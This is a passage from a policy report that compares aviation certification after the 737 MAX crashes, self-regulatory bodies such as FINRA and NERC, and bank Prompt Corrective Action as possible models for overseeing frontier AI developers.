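China's aviation authority was the first national regulator to ground the MAX, on 11 March. By the next day Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and others had done the same. On the evening of 12 March the FAA still said its review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The following morning Boeing called Bahrami with new information, and Canada grounded the plane. The FAA did so later that day, citing evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking data that linked the two crashes.

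The first regulators to ground the MAX acted without secret evidence. They thought two similar crashes of a new plane within five months were enough reason to stop flights until someone could explain the crashes. The FAA wanted data showing that the plane was unsafe, just as the NRC's staff had wanted proof of danger at Davis-Besse. Once it grounded the MAX, the FAA kept it out of service for 20 months.

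### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can take over a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots, and how that system might fail. The FAA must approve new members of an ODA unit, though the company still selects and pays them. The law penalizes managers who interfere with the members' work and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' employees. It also limits what the FAA may delegate on new and critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

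The certification of later MAX models suggests the FAA now does more of the work itself. When it approved the MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the MAX 10's approval in October triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet.

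The next serious failure, however, began in a factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's Renton plant had removed the panel for a repair and that the four bolts meant to hold it were missing when the plane left the plant. The FAA grounded similar planes the next day. Ed Pierson, a supervisor at Renton, had warned Boeing's management in 2018 that schedule pressure was harming quality there and had suggested halting production.

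A later audit by the inspector general also found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight that limited its ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, according to a statement from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA's Boeing Oversight Failures*.

After the door-plug failure, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 planes a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines (Yamat and Funk, 2025). By the summer of 2026, the limit was 47. According to AviationPros, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, has said the company will one day build 63 a month, and that the Renton plant alone could not reach 57 with its current safety and quality processes.

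The cap gave the FAA an option stronger than a warning but less severe than a grounding. It cost Boeing money every month but let airlines keep flying the planes they already had. Boeing could get the cap raised only by satisfying inspectors, so it had a continuing reason to fix its factories, whereas a fine ends once the company pays it.

### How Boeing got its powers back

The FAA took away Boeing's right to issue airworthiness certificates, the final check on each plane, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. But Boeing never lost its ODA status, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025.

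The FAA returned this right in stages. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing certificates for some planes, alternating each week. The FAA (2025) said this would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and to check that employees could report problems without fear of retaliation. The FAA judged from eight months of data that its checks and Boeing's were producing comparable findings. Boeing took over issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes on 20 July 2026. Government inspectors still oversee the factories. Bryan Bedford, who heads the FAA, said they could now concentrate on catching defects earlier (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

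Alternating the checks is a sensible way to test a delegate, because the regulator can compare the company's judgments with its own on similar products. But Boeing knew the FAA was comparing them, so it had a strong incentive to be strict during the trial. The trial also covered only the inspection of finished planes. An employee who reliably spots a loose fitting may still hesitate to tell the FAA that a design feature worth hundreds of millions of dollars is unsafe.

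### Reporting without punishment

Aviation's reputation for learning from mistakes comes more from another system, in which individuals report problems confidentially. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. Similarly, the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did not reach Three Mile Island's operators before a valve stuck there too.

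The FAA responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots were reluctant to report errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, has received the reports since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes information that others can learn from. The FAA promises not to use the reports to punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

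The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with the names still attached. It also excludes deliberate violations, pilots who were not qualified or competent, and pilots the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. Many airlines have separate programs in which a committee from the company, the FAA and usually the union reviews employees' reports and agrees on corrective action.

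These schemes work well for mistakes that many people make and nobody wants to hide. They protect the person who reports, but don't excuse a company for concealing what it knows. They were also designed mainly for people who operate and maintain planes, whereas the people who knew the crucial facts about MCAS were engineers and managers at the manufacturer. A confidential report also doesn't oblige anyone to act. Some US pilots used the NASA system to complain about the MAX after the Lion Air crash, but the plane stayed in service.

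### What frontier AI has in common with aviation

Like Boeing, frontier AI developers know far more about their products than the government does and are racing rivals to market. Anthropic and others have proposed aviation-style oversight for AI. But certification and delegation in aviation depend on conditions that frontier AI only partly meets.

Boeing and the FAA agree on what counts as passing before Boeing begins its flight tests. AI developers have tests for dangerous capabilities, and CAISI runs its own, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides what evidence satisfies them. A delegated employee at an AI company would therefore have no agreed standard to certify against. Even an agreed standard can be flawed, as with MCAS, where the FAA and Boeing had agreed on an assumption about pilots that was wrong.

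Aviation also has extensive accident data. Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, flight recorders survive most crashes, and independent investigators publish the causes. AI developers have detailed logs of how people use their models, which could reveal many near misses, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes from which to calculate a risk. After the first MAX crash, the FAA waited for more data, which came from a second crash. A regulator that required the same kind of proof before acting on a model that might help someone release a pathogen could end up acting only after an epidemic.

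The largest difference between aviation and frontier AI is speed. The FAA spent almost a decade on the MAX-7, a variant of a plane it already knew, whereas frontier developers release new models every few months. An agency that repeated every test would quickly fall behind, which strengthens the case for delegation. But the pace of AI development also leaves less time to find out whether the delegates are trustworthy. The FAA's comparison of its own certificates with Boeing's, for example, took longer than many models stay at the frontier.

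An AI model is easier to withdraw than an aircraft if its developer runs it on its own computers. The developer can cut off every customer within hours, whereas grounding aircraft strands passengers. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, no authority can withdraw it.

If aviation's rules for new designs applied in the case of the biological test three weeks before a release, the model would stay off the market until the agency approved it. The employee who ran the test might also be the agency's representative, but on the MAX, that arrangement alone did not get the simulator result to the FAA. The AI company's employee would also need a clear duty to report a worrying result, even from a test the agency had not listed, and a way to report it without permission from the managers who had set the release date.

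## Brokers, power grids and horse racing: private rule-makers under a supervising agency

The FAA writes aviation's safety rules and lets manufacturers' engineers check that designs comply. In three other US industries, private bodies write the rules as well as check compliance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates stockbrokers, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets standards for the power grid, and the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority regulates doping and track safety in thoroughbred racing. Each of these self-regulatory organizations (SROs) makes rules that bind its whole industry, and a federal commission supervises each one.

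### FINRA and the SEC

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 but left the stock exchanges largely free to govern their own members. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a shotgun kept "behind the door" that he hoped never to use, according to an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed FINRA's predecessor. In 1975, after seeing gaps in self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC control over more of the private bodies' rules and disciplinary decisions.

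FINRA took its present form in 2007. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it, so expulsion usually puts a broker out of business. In the mid-2020s FINRA oversaw about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 people. It had about 4,000 staff and spent well over $1 billion a year, more than a hundred times CAISI's budget. Its money comes mainly from members' fees.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026). Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm. The board approves new rules and sends them to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and decides whether they take effect. If the SEC doesn't decide by its final deadline, at most 240 days after publication, the rule counts as approved. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative,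 though Thomas says it rarely does.

A typical case against a broker goes through four stages:

1. FINRA learns of a problem from an examination, trading data, a customer's complaint or the firm itself. A firm that concludes it has seriously broken securities law must report this to FINRA within 30 days.
2. Examiners tell the firm to correct minor problems and refer serious ones to FINRA's enforcement staff. Most of those cases end in a settlement.
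3. If the firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case. A hearing officer employed by FINRA chairs it, and the other members usually come from the industry.
4. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court of appeals.

This can take years, but the rule on minimum capital works much faster. A broker whose capital falls below the legal minimum must notify the SEC and FINRA the same day and stop doing business until it has restored the money. Nobody has to judge whether the firm has behaved badly. A broker must also warn both regulators within 24 hours if its capital falls below 120 percent of the minimum.

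In the early 2020s FINRA imposed roughly $50 million to $100 million in fines a year. It typically barred about 200 people from the industry annually and expelled a handful of firms. Its largest penalty came in 2021, when it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million in compensation.

Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme is the best-known fraud that FINRA missed. Madoff ran it from inside a member firm and had once chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor then owned. The scheme collapsed in December 2008, when Madoff confessed to his sons and they went to the authorities. Customers' statements at the time showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

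A committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that FINRA had no authority over investment advice, the part of Madoff's business where the fraud took place, but that its examiners had come across suspicious facts they should have pursued. The SEC did have that authority, and its inspector general harshly criticized the agency's work. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and carried out three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never took the basic step of confirming with an outside party that the trades had happened.

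The FINRA committee also looked at Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud. At least five sources warned FINRA's staff about it between 2003 and 2005. The staff hesitated partly because the certificates of deposit Stanford was selling, which came from an offshore bank, might not legally have been securities. In both frauds, the limits of FINRA's jurisdiction gave its staff a reason not to look further. An SRO's examiners will sometimes find signs of a danger outside their jurisdiction, and they need a clear duty to report it to whoever is responsible.

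FINRA's record on ordinary misconduct is mixed too. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that about 7 percent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

### The grid body and its regulator

Electricity companies formed NERC in 1968, three years after a large blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Its standards were voluntary for almost four decades. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to cut back. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working without its operators noticing, so they didn't realize how many lines they were losing and didn't warn neighboring utilities in time. The failure spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

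A joint US-Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC standards, but NERC had no power to fine it. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards binding, which NERC had been asking Congress to do since the 1990s. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) chose NERC as the official standard-setter in 2006, and the first 83 standards became binding in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

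All of NERC's trustees except its chief executive are independent of the industry, but companies strongly influence a standard before it reaches the trustees. Their experts help draft it, and it normally needs two-thirds support in a weighted vote of utilities, generators, large customers and others.

FERC then approves the standard or sends it back. It can order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself, whereas the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules. The 2005 act allows FERC to act against NERC for disobeying an order, so Thomas slightly overstates the limits on FERC when he says that it cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

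Companies themselves report most of the violations that NERC and its regional bodies deal with. NERC can also alert the whole industry when it learns of a new danger. Companies must reply to the most serious kind of alert and explain what they have done, but they don't have to follow its advice.

The three SROs have similar structures, but their supervising agencies have different powers over rules and penalties.

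| | FINRA | NERC | Horse-racing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising agency | SEC | FERC | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) |
| Board | 12 public governors and 10 from the industry | Independent trustees and the chief executive | Five independent members and four from the industry |
| Can the agency rewrite the rules? | Yes | No, but it can reject a standard or order NERC to propose one | Yes, since December 2022 |
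| When does a penalty take effect? | Usually after any SEC appeal, but FINRA's rules have let expulsions take effect sooner | No earlier than the 31st day after NERC notifies FERC | At once, unless a judge or the FTC suspends it |

### When a private body may use public power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US government may not give private persons public authority without supervising how they use it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the modern rule to two Supreme Court cases about coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that bound smaller coal producers to wage and hour agreements between the largest producers and the miners. The Court objected that private persons were regulating their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld a revised law under which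 boards of producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, because the commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Court applied the same idea in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. A private company estimates the cost of a federal telephone subsidy, and the Federal Communications Commission uses those estimates to set what phone companies must pay. Challengers complained that the commission was a rubber stamp. The Court replied that it was enough that the company's proposals could not take effect without the commission's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency therefore needs the power to reject its private partner's proposals, but it doesn't have to show that it often uses that power.

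In the horse-racing cases, courts applied this test to an SRO that makes and enforces rules. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the authority's power to make rules was unconstitutional because the FTC could check only that a rule was consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, for example, the FTC said it had no power to question the authority's policy. Congress responded within weeks by giving the FTC the same power to rewrite the authority's rules that the SEC has over FINRA's.

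In June 2026, the Fifth Circuit concluded in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026) that this amendment had solved the problem with rulemaking, but it struck down the authority's enforcement powers. The authority and its contractor can investigate people, search their property, charge them and fine them without asking the FTC. The FTC can reverse a penalty only after the authority has done most of the enforcing, and many people settle before the FTC sees their case. The authority can also sue for an injunction, and the FTC has no role in that decision.

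One of Duncan's examples is a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer. Private investigators found them, and the authority fined the veterinarian $5,000 and banned the veterinarian for 14 months. It conceded that the veterinarian had bought the substance before it was prohibited and had not tried to use it on a horse. A judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it. The authority had issued more than 3,300 enforcement rulings by June 2026.

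Six months earlier, the Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court was satisfied that an administrative judge and possibly the FTC could review each sanction. It also noted that the FTC could adopt a rule requiring the authority to get permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers were attacking the whole law, they had to show that it could never operate constitutionally. The Fifth Circuit judged the authority by the powers the FTC had kept, while the Sixth Circuit also counted the controls the FTC could add.

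Both sides have asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter, and the federal government is defending the law. Its filing in the Oklahoma case, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), describes the authority as assisting the FTC. The petitions were still pending in September 2026, when Supreme Court Report, a website that makes statistical forecasts from the Court's docket, gave the government's petition a 62 percent chance of a hearing, compared with an average of about 4 percent for such petitions.

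The authority's safety record is encouraging. In 2019, before it existed, 441 thoroughbreds died from racing injuries, according to Sport Resolutions' *US Supreme Court supports law expected to clean up the horse racing*. The authority's 2024 report showed record-low racing deaths, according to UC Davis' *Supreme Court Upholds Horseracing Authority's Governance*. Tracks regulated by the authority had 0.90 deaths per 1,000 starts, compared with 1.53 nationally in 2019. But the national rate had already fallen by about 30 percent between 2009 and 2021, so the authority can't take credit for the whole improvement.

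Companies can also ask a supervising agency for help against an SRO. Churchill Downs, which owns the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and control of its technology, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*.

### Expelling a broker

FINRA faces a similar challenge from the brokerage Alpine Securities. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and securities and charged unfair prices and fees, according to Public Citizen's *DC Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to FINRA by Broker-Dealer*. FINRA then accused Alpine of violating its cease-and-desist order 35,000 times and began a fast-track proceeding to expel the firm. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional.

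In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion during an appeal, but the SEC could have refused without ruling on the merits. The firm could then have gone out of business before any public official decided whether the expulsion was justified. Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling Continued Challenges to FINRA Authority* stresses that the ruling was narrow. It was preliminary, covered only fast-track expulsions and did not cast doubt on sanctions that the SEC had already upheld.

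One judge, Justin Walker, would have gone further. According to Carlton Fields' *Piecing Alpine Together*, he objected that the SEC does not control FINRA's investigations, prosecutions or first rulings. The Fifth Circuit raised much the same objection to the horse-racing authority.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. Both FINRA and the Trump administration had opposed the appeal, but the Justice Department argued that this was the wrong case for deciding how much control the president must have. A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Declines To Hear Constitutional Challenge To FINRA's Enforcement Powers* took this as a sign that the administration was waiting for a better case.

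The same day, FINRA proposed giving firms more time to go to the SEC before certain sanctions take effect, as Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) reported. The sanctions include expulsion and cancellation of membership, according to FindKnowDo's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Challenge to FINRA Powers*. The change would protect firms from a mistaken expulsion, but it could also let a firm that was cheating its customers keep trading for longer.

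FINRA won the next ruling on 23 April 2026, when Judge Beryl Howell dismissed most of the claims by Alpine and a related firm and said the remaining one, about the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported that Howell held that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, and that many of its actions have no legal effect until the SEC approves them. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

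### Who controls the supervisor

An SRO that survives a nondelegation challenge may still face one under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. People who hold continuing federal office and exercise significant federal power must be appointed as the clause prescribes, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. The Fifth Circuit held that the clause doesn't apply to the horse-racing authority's directors because the authority is private. To decide whether a body is private, courts often ask whether the government created it by statute, for public purposes, and kept the power to appoint most of its directors. The authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the law that gave it power, and the government doesn't choose its directors.

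Critics regard this as a technicality. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the authority's directors should have to be appointed in the same way as federal officers because Congress gave them government power. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, makes the same objection to FINRA, whose staff examine firms and enforce federal law without being properly appointed officers. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument to the court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. FINRA's *Brief in Opposition* (2025) describes it as a private corporation continuing a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation. Howell and the Fifth Circuit have so far sided with the SROs on this question.

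The argument matters more since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Court held, six to three, that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to fire members of the FTC, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent Congress had relied on when it created many agencies to work at some distance from the White House. The president can now remove the heads of most such agencies at will, with the Federal Reserve as the main exception, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

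Thomas concludes that a supervising agency's formal independence is no longer much of a reason to choose it. An SRO's own board would have to provide the independence, since the president can't fire its members. But a president who controls the SEC can have it reject or rewrite FINRA's rules and overturn FINRA's decisions. The board is independent only on matters the agency leaves to it, and the courts require the agency to keep the final say on anything important. FINRA and NERC built nearly all of their records under commissioners who had more protection from the White House, so those records are a weaker guide to how an SRO would work now.

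### Does supervision bring back delay?

The Cato Institute essay argues that SROs face a dilemma. If the agency supervises loosely, a private body uses public power without enough accountability, and courts may stop it. If the agency supervises tightly, the approvals and appeals bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. It cites the SEC's growing control over brokers as an example of the second outcome.

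NERC's record supports part of this argument. In April 2013 gunmen fired on an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. On 7 March 2014 FERC ordered NERC to propose a standard on physical security within 90 days. NERC proposed one in 77 days, and FERC took another six months to approve it.

But other delays came from too little supervision. In February 2011 freezing weather shut down power plants in Texas and neighboring states. Staff from FERC and NERC recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter, and NERC issued voluntary advice. It began work on binding rules only after another freeze in 2018. In February 2021 a worse storm hit before any were in force. Millions of Texans lost power and more than 200 people died. FERC approved the first binding cold-weather standards that August, ten years after the first warning.

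Solar power caused a similar problem. From 2016, solar plants were disconnecting unexpectedly during grid faults, and NERC again relied mainly on alerts and guidance. In October 2023, FERC ordered binding standards and set deadlines. When a draft failed to win enough industry votes in 2024, NERC's trustees invoked a special procedure to finish it on time. NERC's usual process lets the companies that must pay for a standard delay it, and FERC's order overcame their resistance.

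NERC's history suggests that an SRO can write a rule quickly if its supervisor sets a deadline, and that the supervisor needs a deadline too. If the SEC misses its deadline for acting on a FINRA rule, the rule is approved automatically. But automatic approval may be hard to reconcile with *Consumers' Research*, which relied on the fact that nothing took effect without the agency's consent. FERC's inability to edit NERC's standards could also be a problem in court because, as Thomas points out, some judges have suggested that a supervisor must have that power. It would be safer for a rule to lapse if the agency did nothing, but an understaffed or unwilling agency could then block rules by ignoring them.

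Penalties need a different answer, because the harm may occur while the agency is reviewing the case. The 31-day wait before NERC's penalties take effect gives FERC time to object, and it does little damage when the penalty is a fine for a past violation. In the hypothetical biological test, however, the model is due for release in three weeks. If a private body's order to delay the release took effect only after a month of agency review, the model would already be on sale. The agency would have to issue a temporary order itself, or the law would have to bar the release during the review.

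## Banking: fixed thresholds that oblige the state to act

US law requires a bank's supervisor to act when the bank's capital falls below set thresholds. A bank's capital is the amount by which its assets exceed its debts, including what it owes to depositors. Losses on bad loans reduce capital first, so the owners bear them. Once the capital is gone, further losses fall largely on the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which guarantees most deposits up to $250,000. Congress created the thresholds in 1991 to limit forbearance, the practice in which supervisors give a failing bank more time in the hope that it will recover.

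### The cost of waiting

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took short-term deposits and lent the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. When interest rates soared around 1980, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their mortgages earned, and they became insolvent. Closing them all would have cost more than their insurance fund held, so regulators relaxed the capital rules and let many stay open. The owners of an insolvent thrift had little left to lose by making risky property loans, because they kept any profit and the insurance fund covered the losses.

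Politicians sometimes pressed regulators to wait. In 1987 examiners in San Francisco recommended seizing Lincoln Savings, a California thrift controlled by Charles Keating, a large political donor. Five senators had already met regulators about Lincoln. The regulators' head office in Washington took the case away from the examiners, and the thrift stayed open until April 1989. Its failure cost the public about $3 billion.

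Between 1980 and 1994, 2,912 banks and thrifts closed or received financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion, according to the *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011) by the inspectors general of the FDIC, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that regulators had often relied on persuasion when they could have used stronger powers, and that known problems went uncorrected. Nobody knows how much of the damage was due to this forbearance, since recessions and interest rates would have ruined many of these firms anyway.

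GAO proposed a system of "tripwires" that would force regulators to act. Risky practices would set off the earliest ones, before a bank had lost any capital. The regulators objected that they needed discretion to judge each bank's circumstances, and doubted that anyone could measure the quality of a bank's management. GAO replied that tripwires would reduce their discretion without eliminating it.

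Congress adopted much of GAO's idea in 1991. It tied mandatory action to capital and told regulators to also set numerical standards for loan quality and earnings. In 1994, amid concerns about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement that those other standards be numerical. Regulators issued general guidelines instead, which left capital as the only automatic trigger.

### Five categories and a deadline

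The system, called Prompt Corrective Action, sorts banks by several ratios. The leverage ratio compares a bank's better-quality capital with its total assets. The other main ratios compare different kinds of capital with assets weighted for risk, so that a government bond counts for less than a business loan. The levels below, in force in mid-2026, come from *Capital measures and capital category definitions* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

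| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
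| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | |

A bank must meet every minimum to count as well or adequately capitalized. The largest banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, and some small ones can use a single, simpler measure instead.

Suppose a small bank has $1 billion in assets, $940 million in deposits and $60 million in capital, all of it common equity. Its leverage ratio is 6 percent, which makes it well capitalized. Assume that its other ratios put it in the same category at each step. The bank then loses $15 million on bad property loans, which reduces its capital to $45 million and its leverage ratio to 4.6 percent, so it is only adequately capitalized. It must get the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers, a quick but unreliable source of money for a bank trying to grow out of trouble.

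Another $10 million loss brings the ratio to 3.6 percent, which makes the bank undercapitalized. Under the U.S. Code, it must stop paying dividends and generally has 45 days to submit a plan to restore its capital. Any parent company must guarantee the plan, up to a limit. The supervisor must monitor the bank closely and normally has 60 days to decide on the plan. Until the supervisor accepts it, the bank generally cannot grow, open branches or enter new lines of business. The restrictions on the bank apply automatically, without an order from the supervisor.

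After a further $10 million loss, the ratio is 2.6 percent and the bank is significantly undercapitalized. The supervisor must now take at least one measure listed in the statute, such as making the bank shrink, replace its managers or close risky businesses. The supervisor must make the bank sell new shares or merge unless it decides that this would not help. Senior executives cannot receive bonuses or raises without the supervisor's permission.

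If the bank loses another $10 million, its capital falls to $15 million, or 1.6 percent of assets, and it becomes critically undercapitalized. Within 90 days the supervisor must appoint a receiver to wind the bank up or, if the FDIC agrees, a conservator to run it. The supervisor can take a different action only if the FDIC agrees and the supervisor documents why that action would work better. A decision to do so lapses after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new one. After about nine months, a bank that is still critically undercapitalized must go into receivership unless it meets strict conditions and the heads of both agencies certify that they expect it to survive.

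The supervisor can therefore still delay, but only if it persuades another agency, puts its reasons in writing and does both again three months later. Under the NRC's action matrix for nuclear plants, by contrast, no set of bad results obliges the regulator to order a shutdown.

### What happened after 2007

The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first serious test, and supervisors largely kept to the deadline. The inspectors general found that, of the 117 banks that became critically undercapitalized between January 2006 and March 2010, supervisors closed 105 within 90 days and the rest within 129. In GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), regulators said the rule helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to give them more time. The median failed bank reported equity of 1.76 percent of its assets one quarter before failure, compared with minus 1.03 percent in the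 earlier crisis.

The closures were still expensive. GAO looked at 270 banks that failed after becoming undercapitalized or worse, and every one cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent at 25 banks that failed without triggering the system. The difference was not statistically significant after GAO adjusted for the banks' condition. However, the comparison covers only failed banks. FDIC officials said that many banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and some of those banks may have survived as a result.

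Losses were high partly because banks overstated their capital. They often admitted that loans had gone bad only after examiners insisted. In 190 failures, the FDIC's advisers valued the assets at a median of 36 percent below book value. At the invented bank, that discount would leave about $611 million to repay $940 million in deposits. Capital could also fall too fast for the intermediate steps to help. Of 108 failed banks that the inspectors general reviewed, 20 dropped straight from adequately capitalized or better to critically undercapitalized.

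Supervisors usually knew about the trouble much earlier. GAO found that more than 80 percent of the failed banks it reviewed had been on a watch list, typically for well over a year, but that supervisors often took no enforcement action or acted only in the final days. Congress had written provisions that let supervisors act on bad management or risky lending before capital fell, but most agencies rarely used them. Examiners said they felt they had few options while a bank's profits and capital looked strong. Supervisors generally met the legal deadline for acting, but often waited when they could choose the timing.

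GAO also found measures that gave more warning. In early 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 1.3 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6 percent at comparable healthy banks. A year later, the figures were 4.5 and 1.3 percent. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers, and they generally agreed. The automatic triggers are still capital ratios, although some of the minimums are now higher.

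An earlier trigger would catch more failing banks but would also force some healthy ones to take costly and unnecessary measures. It might also be enforced more strictly against small firms than large ones. The median bank in GAO's group of 270 had only $263 million in assets, and some officials told GAO that large banks were more likely to get financial help or extra time. A government might likewise be reluctant to enforce a deadline against one of its few frontier AI developers.

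### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology companies deposited money they had raised from investors. Most of these deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank put much of the deposited money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure.

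SVB's capital ratios hardly reflected the loss. The risk weights for these securities were low because the borrowers were almost certain to repay, but a safe bond still loses value when rates rise. Accounting rules also let a bank record securities at cost if it plans to hold them until they mature. At the end of 2022, SVB's leverage ratio was about 8 percent, above the 5 percent it needed to count as well capitalized. But the securities it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than they cost, a loss nearly equal to its parent company's equity of about $16 billion.

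SVB had also chosen to leave unrealized losses on its other securities out of its regulatory capital, as the Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) explains. Including them would have lowered its capital significantly, but SVB would still have been well capitalized.

When SVB failed, the Federal Reserve had 31 supervisory findings open against the bank and its parent, excluding consumer issues. Six, from November 2021, concerned how SVB managed its cash and funding, and three, from May 2022, concerned its board, internal auditors and risk management. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank handled interest-rate risk, but they did not issue a formal finding until November 2022. They were still preparing to downgrade its rating for that risk when it failed.

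The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* blames SVB's directors and managers first but calls its own supervision "too deliberative". In November 2021 a new supervisory team considered lowering SVB's rating for governance. Federal Reserve staff in Washington let the team postpone that year's rating so it could gather more support, and the downgrade came in August 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. Strong profits had made SVB's weaknesses seem less urgent. Staff also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement, about its information technology, but then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

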